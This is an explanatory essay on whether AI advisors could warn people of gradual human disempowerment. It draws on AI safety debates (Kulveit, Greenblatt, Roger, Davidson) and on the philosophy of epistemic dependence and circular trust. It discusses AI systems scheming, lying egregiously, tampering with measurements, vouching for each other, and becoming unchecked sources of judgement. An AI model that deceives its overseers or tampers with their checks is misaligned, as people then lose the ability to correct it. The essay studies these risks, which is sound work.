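# Relying on AI Advisors to Detect Human Disempowerment: The Problem of Epistemic Dependence

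## The proposal that AI advisors would warn people of lost control

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human work and decisions. It involves no sudden takeover and doesn't require AI to rebel, and someone may have a good reason for each change. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, disagree about how likely this process is and whether people would notice it in time.

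A common answer to the worry that people will lose control to AI is that AI advisors would warn them. By the time AI systems can run companies and ministries, they should also be able to forecast where a given arrangement leads, so anyone about to lose control could ask them. The objection is that if people can detect the loss only through advice they cannot check, they have already handed over the judgement that matters most. How strong this objection is depends on what the proposal claims and on the account of power it was meant to rebut.

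### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept of gradual disempowerment in *Position*, a paper on existential risk that first circulated in January. They argue that modern institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. An institution that depends on people has to keep them alive, reasonably content and able to work, whatever its leaders want. If AI can do the work, that need disappears, and people lose a protection most of them never knew they had.

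In the economy, the loss of control starts with wages. As AI systems take over more work, people earn a smaller share of income and so have less influence as customers. A government that lives off taxes on automated firms likewise has less reason to fear its citizens. In this argument it resembles a rentier state, which lives on oil or mineral income and is often poorly accountable to a public whose taxes it can do without. The loss is least obvious in culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise sceptical review, singles out the cultural argument as strong. Until now, a culture that made its members unable to work would have undermined itself, which kept cultural change within limits that people could survive, but those limits no longer hold once human labour is obsolete.

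Each loss makes the others harder to resist. Economic power brings political influence and shapes culture, and changes in culture affect how people vote and spend. A voter who wants to tax automated firms needs a government that still responds to voters and a public debate in which the case for the tax can be heard. The automation that made the tax attractive may already have weakened both.

In the online discussion that followed, one author described a more concrete scenario. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some officials want its governing instructions to favour world peace, others want them to put domestic interests first, and the instructions become a muddle of both. Factions then compete to edit them. The result is a system devoted to the growth of a particular power structure, with everyone else permanently marginalised, even though nobody has lost control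 of a machine in the usual sense.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for making individual AI systems do what their designers intend are not enough to prevent people from losing influence, and that a permanent, global loss could end in human extinction. Their argument is conceptual, and critics have criticized it for that. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, asked for one plausible step-by-step story in which power ends up with AI systems and not with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. In particular, he asked how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding the power. That second outcome would still be terrible for most people, but it would leave some people in charge, and the advisor proposal depends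 largely on them.

### The proposal in its strongest form

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people want it to. Single-single alignment means that one AI system reliably does what one person or organisation wants. The term does not cover what happens when millions of such pairs compete. An AI advisor is an AI system that a person asks for information, forecasts or recommendations, but the person still formally makes the decision. An AI representative acts on the person's behalf, for instance by negotiating or managing assets.

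In comments on the paper, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that gradual disempowerment was plausible if developers solved single-single alignment at little extra cost. His most basic reason was that people would train AI advisors and ask them what would happen under various ways of governing and aligning AI. If the answer was total human disempowerment, people would choose something else. He thought this was a reason not to expect large classes of problems, provided the aligned systems were also wise.

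He expected organisations to remain under the explicit control of people. A for-profit company exists to serve its shareholders, who do not benefit from ending up dead or powerless, and he thought democratic governments were similar in this respect. The people running organisations would be too shrewd to put an AI in charge with instructions to pursue the organisation's mission over the wishes of those who currently hold power. They would also want the AIs inside the organisation to be honest, at least with them, and could vote to change course if things became dangerous. If some organisations still escaped human control, advisors would make this clear to everyone else, who could turn to the courts or other mechanisms before more than a fraction of the world's resources had been lost.

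Greenblatt argued that selfishness is sufficient, because board members, shareholders and governments will care a lot about whether a change of structure would strip them of power. He granted that institutions might delude large numbers of people, and that some people might grab power by denying others access to advisors or manipulating what those advisors told them. But he did not accept that very powerful people would fail to ask for any advice before the organisations they ran had deluded them. Humans as a whole can keep control even if only some of them ask in time.

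The proposal is also compatible with extensive automation. Critics objected that a firm that stopped to consult its human managers would lose to one that let AI decide. Greenblatt replied that he had claimed only that people would ask for advice, not that advice would replace automated decisions. He thought handing decisions to AI was fine (Tom Davidson has defended a similar position) and that the question was who ultimately got to spend the profits. An owner could leave every operational decision to AI and still occasionally ask whether the arrangement would leave the owner in control next year.

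The proposal is hard to dismiss because it requires much less than it first appears to. It doesn't require a well-informed public or a cautious industry. One participant in the discussion argued that if an aligned AI with general human-level ability cannot notice the problem and tell people to stop, then people could not have noticed it either, and they would do better to work on something more tractable.

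Greenblatt excluded from his claim problems that require coordination to solve, where everyone may know what is coming but be unable to stop it alone. He also said that his argument was not conclusive, because in principle the parties could reach an equilibrium in which each seeks power, the harm they do to one another leaves them all with almost nothing, and some non-human entity ends up with the rest. He saw no very plausible case for this outcome and thought Kulveit and colleagues had not made one. He did take seriously some dangers that he considered separate from gradual disempowerment, including human power grabs and a society that reasons badly because developers trained its AIs to reason badly or because people deferred to AIs too little.

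As a further condition, he wrote that the advice would be useful unless the AIs were straightforwardly misaligned in this context, by which he meant that they intentionally gave bad advice or did not disclose that they were not really trying.

### The assumption that AIs will not lie egregiously

Roger explicitly stated a version of that condition. He listed three properties that he expected the world to keep. Two are political: no powerful society gives productive AIs strong property rights before it is fairly confident of their alignment, and no war breaks out that could destroy humanity. The third, which he called baseline alignment, is that AIs follow their creators' intentions well enough that the creators can fairly easily prevent egregious lying and tampering with measurements if they want to. Baseline alignment also covers the later systems that an AI helps build.

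If the proposal holds, owners of capital still know what their AIs are doing and can redirect them. Politicians still know what effects the state's AIs have, even if the process inside becomes a black box, and can replace a system whose results are obviously bad. Roger supposed that AIs would sometimes lie, as companies do today, but that the law would forbid it and an AI "police" could keep the amount of lying low.

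He gave rough odds for the ways this could fail. In AIs able to replace humans, he put perhaps a 20% chance on scheming, in which a system secretly works against its overseers while appearing to cooperate. Even without scheming, he gave perhaps a 10% chance that AIs would lie egregiously and tamper with measurements despite some effort to stop them. If the 10% applies to the 80% of cases without scheming, the combined chance is 28%. Both figures were guesses in a comment, each hedged with a "maybe", and a scheming system might not always lie successfully. The assumption would still fail in roughly a quarter of cases by its proponent's own estimates.

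That matters more because Roger agreed that if the world ever lost one of his three properties, especially baseline alignment, the feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe would make it hard to regain. He therefore recommended working directly to make the properties true. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the original paper, agreed that people could probably prevent egregious lying, but replied that much of the harm he had in mind doesn't require outright lies.

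### Objections about power and incentives

Several replies to Greenblatt accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the advisors exist and give correct answers, and then discuss what happens next.

Jan Kulveit asks who the "we" questioning the AIs would be. Greenblatt pictures individual people in control of organisations. In Kulveit's experience, even chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institution they nominally lead. They receive a share of the power, money and status, and in exchange they do what the institution requires, mostly without noticing the bargain. Organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. If developers align AIs to organisations, and organisations care about people much less than they seem to, then well-aligned AI speeds up people's loss of control. Kulveit does not think current systems are aligned to individual users, or that anybody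 is seriously trying to make them so. Greenblatt agrees that an AI aligned to the literal mission of, say, a non-profit would be a problem, but he expects people to be too careful of their own position to build one.

Kulveit also imagined a citizen asking a helpful, harmless and honest AI about the future. The AI confirms that the country is on a path to gradual disempowerment and that avoiding it would take a massive reform of government. But it says it cannot advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because doing so would be illegal and government-aligned overseers monitor it. It offers some mental health advice instead. The warning is correct, but it leaves the citizen with no more power than before, because a system that obeys the law and its operator may be unable to help with a remedy that threatens either.

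People may also not want to hear a warning. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, half-seriously proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI built to satisfy the preferences of unwise people will not create wisdom they lack. Someone may prefer not to question a cherished belief or cause conflict, and an AI that respects such a preference is still aligned with that person even if the person suffers for it. Developers could build a system that pushes its users towards wiser choices, but the developers would then be influencing those choices, and it would be harder to say that the user is in control. Byrnes described himself as torn between this view and something close to Greenblatt's.

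One defence of the proposal is that people who ignore good advice reduce only their own share of the future. Humans would then suffer a one-time loss of influence, possibly a large one. Byrnes answered that this defence fails wherever safety depends on nearly everyone cooperating. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to end a race to cut back AI oversight, but the other half think the treaty is stupid, the race continues.

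David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote the paper, thought people who heeded the warnings would lose out to competitors. Decision-makers who gave up an advantage because it led to disempowerment would struggle to stay in power, and those who cared most about immediate survival would replace them. In his simple model, two teams of humans and AIs, A and B, compete, and each week the team with more power survives. The humans in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in B ask for the same thing but require that they be sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicted that A would survive but its humans would no longer be in power.

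Greenblatt disputed the setup. He saw no reason why the winner should take everything, and he wanted to know how much the constraint really costs. Suppose that B's lead over A, in months, is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and +3. If alignment is already solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does while deferring to its humans on how to use the resources in the long run. The constraint then costs almost nothing, and B wins about half the time. If alignment is unsolved, B might spend a month on it for a 50% chance of success. B now wins the race only with a lead of more than one month, which has probability 2/6, and the humans keep control in half of those cases:

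2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

That is a third of the original chance. But Greenblatt pointed out that this is a failure of technical alignment, made worse by a rival who does not care, and he would not call it gradual disempowerment. He thought the disagreement was about whether safety is a one-time burden or a recurring one. That seems right in the model. A one-time burden on B lowers its odds, while one that recurs every week would erode any lead.

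Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another of the paper's authors, concentrated his reply on the coordination problems that Greenblatt had made an exception for. He wrote that the paper's claim is that even fully aligned personal representatives might not solve important collective action problems in people's favour. He was not certain of this, and considered it an empirical question whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. For example, several small states in an arms race might use AI diplomats to end it. But the diplomats might instead compete to make binding threats first, or the states with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated settlement for fear that it would later leave them without power. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud still held that solving alignment would not be enough, and put the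 chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%.

Another participant pointed to climate change, where expert reports have warned of the consequences for years and governments have still done too little. Roger doubted that the reports were that gloomy. The comparison does show that a warning may not lead to an adequate response, but it is weak evidence of how people would act if warned that they personally were about to lose power.

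Inequality between advisors is a further difficulty. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argued that if every person had a personally aligned AI, companies and states would presumably have them too, and could spend far more on computation. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but the company still relies on human brains, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit it. A cheap personal AI would probably lose to the company's best one. Elsewhere, Kulveit wrote that he would expect the government's many stronger systems to persuade his own AI representative of whatever the government wanted.

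Limiting companies to AIs equal in ability to people's personal AIs would not remove the gap, because a company can build its systems to share information and act together, while personal AIs serve people who want different things. Kulveit thought people would need something like a state devoted to empowering its citizens. He conceded that nobody has a good theory of how differences in cognitive power change the bargains parties reach. His research group tried to study this with AIs that bargain and negotiate, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

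Even so, the two sides disagree less about remedies than the argument suggests, and both would rather have AI representatives than not. Kulveit and colleagues recommended developing AI delegates in their own paper, and Kulveit still thinks such representatives help at the margin. Kulveit noted that Greenblatt's later *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (May 2025) also recommended them among the best approaches.

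Krueger also made a passing point about assurance, the evidence that a system is trustworthy. He expected high-quality assurance to remain extremely costly even if developers solved alignment. Without strong assurance, it would be irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned AI, because from the outside the risk would look the same as with a misaligned one. Greenblatt's argument begins with an advisor that gives a sound answer and ends with people who act on it. Even if the right people ask in time, the advisor is free to help and no competitor punishes them for listening, they would still need some way of knowing that the answer was sound.

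## Epistemic dependence, delegated judgement and loss of control

An owner who asks an AI whether she will still control her company next year is relying on it as people already rely on doctors and mechanics. Philosophers call it epistemic dependence when people believe something on someone else's word because they lack the evidence or skill to establish it themselves. Almost everyone who believes that smoking causes lung cancer believes it this way. If such dependence were enough for a loss of control, people would have lost control long before computers existed. Critics of AI advisors therefore have to identify a kind of dependence that is worse than the ordinary kind.

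### When it is rational not to think for oneself

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a simple structure for ordinary dependence on experts. A layperson, B, believes a claim, p, because an expert, A, believes it, and B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's evidence is about A, for instance that A trained for years and examined the data, and it adds nothing to the case for p. A heart scan, for example, doesn't become stronger evidence because a cardiologist tells the patient what it shows. A chain of such appeals can run through any number of people, but somebody at the end of it must have the evidence for p.

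B may not only have failed to look into the question but also be unable to carry out the inquiry, to judge A's evidence or perhaps even to understand it. Hardwig used himself as an example. He believed in relativity, but after struggling unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, he suspected that he could never follow the case for it. He still thought his belief was rational, because otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more.

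Hardwig also argued that thinking for oneself can be irrational. Someone who always insisted on it would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is any good. If the expert dismisses it, the layperson should usually give way, even if the objection still seems sound. Scientists also defer to one another in this way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in it was reached.

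As the one exception to deference, Hardwig allowed a layperson to refuse if there is reason to think the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer, or is covering for colleagues. He noted that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can expose a dishonest colleague by testing his arguments. The case for deference therefore depends on competent peers who would catch a fraud. A layperson who checks one expert by asking another is, in Hardwig's view, only relying on more experts, and this risks a regress if each new expert must also be vouched for.

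### From weighing advice to having no way out

People rely on sources in several ways, and Hardwig's argument does not support all of them equally. A juror who hears an expert witness weighs the testimony against the other evidence. A patient who accepts a diagnosis because the doctor is more likely to be right defers, but she keeps her own reasons and can return to them if the treatment fails. In delegated judgement, the expert's verdict replaces the person's own reasons, so her assessment no longer affects the answer. Sometimes a person cannot withdraw her reliance, because something prevents her from stopping, she has nothing to fall back on, or she would never learn that she should stop.

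In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons rather than adding to them. She calls this preemption. The person still has her other reasons but stops using them, much as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not weigh the law against being late. Jennifer Lackey argues against this view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018).

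The main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is about accuracy. Suppose that an advisor gets 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, a layperson gets 60% right, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42

The advisor is right in 36 of those 42 disagreements per hundred questions. If the layperson always follows the advisor, she is right 90% of the time, but if she sticks to her own view in a third of the disagreements, chosen without skill, she is right 80% of the time. Zagzebski also cites experiments with a light that flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People vary their guesses to match the frequencies, which works out to being right only about 62.5% of the time.

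Lackey replies that the layperson would do equally well if she kept her own reasons and always gave the advisor's word more weight. The figures therefore support following the advisor, but not setting one's own reasons aside. She could even beat the advisor's 90% by overriding it only when she is certain that it is wrong. If five of its ten errors per hundred are obvious to her, and she overrides only those, she scores 95%. This works only if she can tell certainty from stubbornness, and it requires her to keep using what she knows.

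Lackey quotes Zagzebski's answer to the problem of blatant errors. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient will trust the doctor less than her own belief that this is too many, and the doctor will stop being an authority for her. Lackey asks how the prescription could strike the patient as absurd if she has set aside her other evidence. Lackey seems to have the better of this exchange, but neither theory solves the harder problem of errors that a layperson cannot recognise.

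The more important objection for the question of control is that relying on an authority can leave a person poorly prepared to judge without it. Someone who has taken its word for years has had little reason to collect evidence, listen to opponents or think the matter through. If she then finds that the authority was no good, she has little basis for her own judgement, and Lackey calls the likely result an epistemic catastrophe. Someone who delegates a judgement can therefore unintentionally lose the ability to take it back.

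Zagzebski's *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017) holds that the only ultimate test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything else in one's mind, now and in the future. In principle, then, a person can still come to reject what an authority has told her. But the test is weak if the authority supplied most of the beliefs and standards she reflects with. Lackey gives the example of someone who grew up among white supremacists and whose beliefs survive careful reflection because the community also shaped the standards she judges them by.

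### An alarm, a surgeon, an accountant and a briefing

People can't see or smell carbon monoxide, so a household depends completely on its alarm to detect this deadly gas. The household has delegated the judgement, and it would be foolish not to. It can still check the alarm, however. On many models the test button tests only the electronics and the horn, but a technician can test the sensor by releasing a known amount of gas near it. A second alarm from another maker is cheap, and the household can replace the first whenever it likes.

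A patient choosing a surgeon is less helpless than she may feel. She can ask other doctors, get a second opinion and, where hospitals publish results, look at how earlier patients fared. She can also ask questions herself, though Hardwig thought that good questions from a layperson would expose only the more obvious quacks. She can refuse the operation until the anaesthetic takes effect. She then cannot withdraw for a few hours, but she agreed to this beforehand, other staff are present, and she will usually learn roughly whether the operation worked.

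A business owner whose accountant also writes the audit is in a worse position than a surgical patient, even if she understands her books far better than the patient understands surgery. An audit is supposed to catch the accountant's mistakes and thefts, but this one will be clean whether he is honest and careful or embezzling, so it tells her almost nothing about him. She could hire an outside auditor or ask the bank for its own statements, but a clean audit gives her no reason to.

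A head of state who gets all her briefings from one source depends on it, on every subject, to describe what is happening, pick the matters that need her attention, and report how her last decisions turned out. She has the legal authority to dismiss the source, but she would then know very little, and the briefings may have led her to distrust the people who might have warned her.

The owner and the head of state are worse off because one source produces both the advice and the evidence about whether to follow it, so a fault in the advice doesn't show up when they check it. The difference isn't that they understand less, since nobody can sense carbon monoxide at all. For the head of state, even a disaster might be reported as someone else's failure. Her right to dismiss the source gives her little protection if nothing ever prompts her to use it.

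An AI advisor could end up in any of these positions. One that reads mammograms is like the alarm, since biopsies and later scans can show whether it was right. One that keeps a company's accounts, forecasts its future and also tells the owner she is still in charge is like the accountant. If the journalists, regulators and rivals who might contradict it all use the same system, the owner is in much the same position as the head of state.

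### What is new when the advisor is an AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) writes that some narrow AI systems may already be reliable enough to count as epistemic authorities. If so, the accuracy argument implies that users should replace their own reasons with the system's output. Lange rejects this conclusion because he thinks the objections to such preemption are stronger for AI. Users who have watched a system outperform people may assume that it has already taken into account whatever they know. The system may not hesitate or show doubt as a struggling human expert would. And if it returns only a verdict, a doctor who sets aside her own reasoning has no other reasoning to replace it. This last objection applies less clearly to language models, which explain their answers at length, though their explanations may not describe what produced the answers.

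Lange would have people treat the output as one reason among others. His rule is to defer by default, but to hold back or reconsider in four circumstances:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

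Awkwardly, Lange's rule implies that the owner who asks about next year should not simply defer to the AI's answer, whether it is a warning or a reassurance. Nobody has tested any system on forecasts of a permanent, society-wide loss of human control, because no such loss has happened. At best, the system she consults has been tested on smaller, shorter-term questions. She would notice recurring errors only if she learned the correct answers from somewhere else. A second AI might disagree with the first, but if it was trained on similar data, its agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. She would also have to guess what the system might have overlooked, although it has read far more than she has. Lange accepts that few current systems will easily qualify for deference.

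Lange also expects his rule to slow the loss of human expertise, since users must stay competent enough to notice the exceptions. But requiring this competence doesn't ensure that users will keep it. Someone who rightly defers in 99 cases out of 100 gets little practice at noticing the exception, and it would take experiments to find out how reliance develops with use.

A different worry is that nobody can take responsibility for the advice. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, begins by distinguishing trust from reliance. A climber whose rope breaks is disappointed in the rope, but a scientist whose colleague fakes data has been betrayed. Only an agent who can take responsibility for their actions can betray anyone, so it only makes sense to trust such agents in this way. On the view Koskinen defends, scientists who can't check one another's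 work need this kind of trust. Until recently, their use of instruments fitted this view too. A biologist doesn't have to understand her microscope as long as someone does, takes responsibility for it and deserves her trust. The household with the alarm is likewise trusting the engineers.

For many AI systems no such person exists. Koskinen borrows a concept from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process essentially opaque to someone if, because of the kind of being they are, they could never know everything about it that matters to what they learn from it. Her example is a small printed patch that made image classifiers identify a scene as a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. It is not entirely clear why this works. She argues that if even the developers cannot follow how a system reaches its results, nobody can take full and informed responsibility for those results, and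 scientists who use the system are relying on it blindly.

Koskinen considers a reply by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who hold that people may rely on a process they can't see into if it consistently gives reliable results. People can establish this by validating the results, testing how robust they are, reviewing past successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that this describes scientific practice well, but objects that it leaves out responsibility. For an image classifier, the reply looks stronger than she allows, because the tests can expose a fault whether or not anyone understands it. Opacity also can't be the whole problem, since, as she says, researchers' own thinking is not fully transparent to them. But an AI system has no obvious equivalent to the reputation and career that a human colleague could lose.

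If nobody can validate forecasts of lost control, a record of reliable results on other questions is little evidence that the forecasts are accurate, and people have to rely on holding someone accountable instead. A court could hold a developer liable for a system the developer did not understand, just as an owner can be liable for a dangerous animal. But the court would first have to learn of the failure. If the advice about loss of control was wrong, the people with a claim might no longer have the power to enforce it.

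The developer also has its own interests, so Hardwig's exception for experts with a stake in the answer is relevant again. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson is sceptical about gradual disempowerment but tries to build the best case for it. In one version, companies stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes the companies look bad. They refuse to admit this even internally, so their own owners and employees lose access to truthful advice, and no AI warns anyone as catastrophe approaches. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not a large threat. He argued that AI will have to be truthful where people can check it, which might well carry over to other questions, and that employees would have strong reasons to want honest systems. The first argument depends on whether honesty does carry over to questions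 that people can't check.

### Whether relying on a good advisor is a loss of control

Suppose the advisor is honest and nearly always right. Davidson thinks people could gain control by handing decisions to such a system. He describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and says aligned AI could deal much better with complex problems, which could increase people's "effective control" of their situation. He compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. Humans would make almost none of the decisions, which he thinks is good as long as the decisions serve them or are what they would have wanted. Similarly, a passenger who wants to reach Lisbon is more likely to get there if a trained pilot flies the plane than if she flies it herself.

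The political philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her choices, even if they never use it. The slave of a kind master may do as she pleases all day, but only because he lets her, and she has good reason to keep him in a friendly mood. Pettit calls this domination and defines freedom as its absence. Interference does not dominate a person who controls it. If someone gives a friend the key to her drinks cabinet and tells him not to return it until morning, he does not dominate her by refusing to give it back that night.

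An advisor can have such power even though anyone can ignore advice, because Pettit counts manipulation as interference, and this includes deceiving people and controlling which options they consider. A source that could mislead the head of state at will, without her finding out, would have power over her choices even if every briefing so far had been accurate. Pettit also holds that only agents can dominate, whether individuals or organised groups. It is debatable whether an AI system is an agent, but a company that can retrain the system or edit its instructions clearly is one.

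Some of the disagreement is about facts. Davidson guesses that aligned AI, human wealth and formal political power would together be enough to keep decisions in people's interests, and that competition would not overwhelm these safeguards. His case against keeping humans in charge assumes strong evidence of deep alignment. Without that evidence, he would want a human to be the ultimate owner of any company that AIs run. Anyone less confident about alignment or about coordination between rivals will see more danger in the same arrangement.

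The two views would still differ if everyone agreed on the facts, because one defines control as things turning out as people want, and the other as people being able to contest and reverse what others do to them. An advisor might always recommend what people would choose if they understood everything, even though nobody could overrule it or would notice if it changed. On the first view, these people would have more control than anyone has ever had. On Pettit's account, they would be like the slave with the kind master, because everything they enjoy would depend on a power they can't check. Conversely, a country that can dismiss its advisors at any time might do so and then cause a famine through its own mistakes. Nobody would have dominated its citizens, but they would have little effective control over their situation.

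A difficulty with the first meaning is that outcomes can match what people want because an advisor has changed what they want. Kulveit made a similar point about culture in the discussion of Davidson's post, arguing that culture largely sets people's preferences, so whoever produces most of it has great influence over what consumers demand. Davidson answered that humans would own the AIs that produce the culture. That helps only if ownership still brings real control, which Kulveit doubts. He pointed to Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from medieval customs collectors. The king once had a lot of say over the money and now has hardly any, though the office still bears his title. Another participant objected that English kings did not lose their powers without noticing. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later kings gave way with such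 examples in mind. The monarchy is still a good example of a title outlasting the power it once carried, though a poor one of power being lost unnoticed.

Pettit's standard allows people to depend on experts whom they can't second-guess, which usually leaves them better off. A patient may let a surgeon's judgement replace hers entirely, provided that she can refuse beforehand and that a hospital or a court can punish him if he abuses his position. On this account, dependence becomes domination when people have no way to withdraw or complain, however good the advice is.

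In practice, both views therefore require some check on the advisor. Davidson's view requires strong evidence that the advisor is aligned before the handover, and people who want to avoid domination need the power to dismiss the advisor and some way of knowing when to use it. The head of state with one source of briefings has the formal power to dismiss it, but all her evidence about it comes from the source itself.

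## The regress argument, premise by premise

On the question of whether people are still in control, critics of AI advisors fear that whole societies could end up like the head of state who gets every briefing from one source. Their objection has four steps:

1. In the feared situation, people can learn that they are losing control only from AI advice.
2. They cannot check that advice without relying on AI again.
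3. Letting advice one cannot check settle a question is delegating the judgement.
4. So people have already delegated the judgement whether they have lost control.

This version is a reconstruction. People who write about AI advisors have published its parts, but apparently nobody has put them together.

Some parts of the regress argument come from people who like the idea of AI advisors. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that trusted advisors would warn against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems and progress accelerates sharply. He also lists two separate doubts, that the advice would be difficult to validate and that there is a risk of a slippery slope towards disempowering human decision-makers. In the regress argument these are the same worry, because relying on advice that nobody can validate means losing control.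 His later post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, compares advisors to the navigation system of a ship approaching a waterfall. He says that this picture depends entirely on the system reasoning soundly, and he worries that developers will train away any concerns their AIs have about AI development. The comparison understates the problem in premise 1, because a crew can usually hear a waterfall without the navigation system.

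Others have stated parts of premise 2. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that powerful tools could steer people's thinking away from the truth "in ways that we fail to detect", because the correct answers are hard to establish. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes that if systems were so complex that only AI could align them, people would still have to decide whether that AI was trustworthy enough to do so. Krueger raised a similar problem about current practice, commenting that OpenAI seemed to be relying heavily on AI in its investigations, which could call the findings into question.

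A personal essay, *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, comes closest to the argument's conclusion. It predicts that people will get no warning and will discover late that they have stopped judging for themselves, because each step towards that point was sensible. It gives only about a 40% chance that this adds up to meaningful long-term disempowerment.

Premises 1 to 3 do not quite entail step 4. A careful person could ask the advisor and not rely on its answer. She would not have delegated the judgement, but she still wouldn't know whether she had lost control. Strictly, the conclusion applies only to people who rely on the answer. The advisor proposal assumes that people would, so this gap is little help to its defenders. The word "already" is accurate for people who rely on the answer, because they delegate the judgement when they decide to rely on it, before they know whether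 it will be a warning or a reassurance.

### Asking a second advisor

Suppose an owner asks advisor A whether she will still control her company next year, and A says yes. She doubts A's honesty, so she asks advisor B, which examines A and calls it honest. B's answer helps only if B is honest, so she asks C about B. The regress is that each source of trust needs another to vouch for it. The series can go on forever, return to an advisor she has already asked about, or stop at something she accepts on grounds other than an advisor's word.

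Alston (1986) argues in *Epistemic Circularity* that a person may perhaps hold infinitely many beliefs, but nobody can carry out any demonstration with infinitely many steps. He adds that people have a limited variety of sources, so anyone who keeps asking will fairly soon return to one they have used before. The owner would return to one quickly, because only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. In practice, she must either argue in a circle or stop at some point.

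Extra advisors can still be worth asking, and a simple model shows when. Suppose that each advisor has a 10% chance of being dishonest. Honest advisors always judge one another correctly, and dishonest ones vouch for everybody. If their faults are independent, B vouches for A whenever A is honest, and also when both are dishonest:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

A is dishonest in only 0.01 of that 0.91, so B vouching for A lowers the chance that A is dishonest from 10% to about 1.1%. If C then vouches for B, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose the advisors share a training method, and are all dishonest if it has a certain flaw and all honest if it doesn't. Then B and C would vouch in either case, and the chance stays at 10% however many advisors she asks.

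The owner therefore needs to know whether the advisors' faults are independent. If she learns this from an advisor, the regress continues, because she must then check that advisor too. If she instead knows who built each system and how, she has part of what she needs to stop the regress. The post *stop asking large language models to verify large language* calls AI systems checking one another's output a "circular trust problem", though in the model, the problem seems less severe for systems that go wrong in different ways.

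### Why a gauge cannot vouch for itself

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to use reason to prove that reason is reliable. He compared it to trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the man would say yes whether or not he was honest.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel devised a less obvious case. Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge happens to be accurate, and she believes whatever it reads, although she has no evidence that it is reliable. One morning she sees that it reads full, so she believes that the tank is full. She puts these two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge was right this time. She does the same when it reads half and when it reads a quarter. After a few weeks the gauge has a perfect record, and she infers that it is reliable.

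Each step looks reasonable, and Roxanne's conclusion is true. But she would have recorded the same perfect score if the gauge had been stuck on full since she bought the car. The probability of a perfect record is 1 whether or not the gauge works, so the record should not change her confidence. If she began 60% confident that the gauge works, her odds were 60 to 40, and multiplying them by 1/1 leaves them unchanged. Vogel called this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. Roxanne could check the gauge independently by draining the tank into a measuring can, which would show the true amount even if the gauge were wrong.

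The owner can make Roxanne's mistake without noticing it. Suppose that each month her advisor tells her what share of the company's decisions still follows her instructions, and she compares this with the decision log. If the advisor also compiles the log, 24 matches over two years give her no more reason to trust the advisor than she had at the start. Yet the long record may feel more convincing to her than the advisor's statement that it is honest.

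One way to rule out bootstrapping is to say that a source gives knowledge only to someone who already knows it is reliable. Philosophers have found this rule hard to accept. To know that a source is reliable, one must know that some of its reports are true, and checking them requires either the same source or another already known to be reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the ancient problem of the criterion, and it threatens to leave people with no knowledge at all. Yet without the rule, bootstrapping is hard to exclude. Stewart Cohen argues that bootstrapping is a problem for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before one has justification for thinking the source reliable. It makes little difference whether the theory defines justification by evidence or by reliability.

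The owner doesn't have to solve the problem of general scepticism. She already relies on her eyes and memory, and whether she can use them to test the advisor depends on whether they give her any access to the facts it reports.

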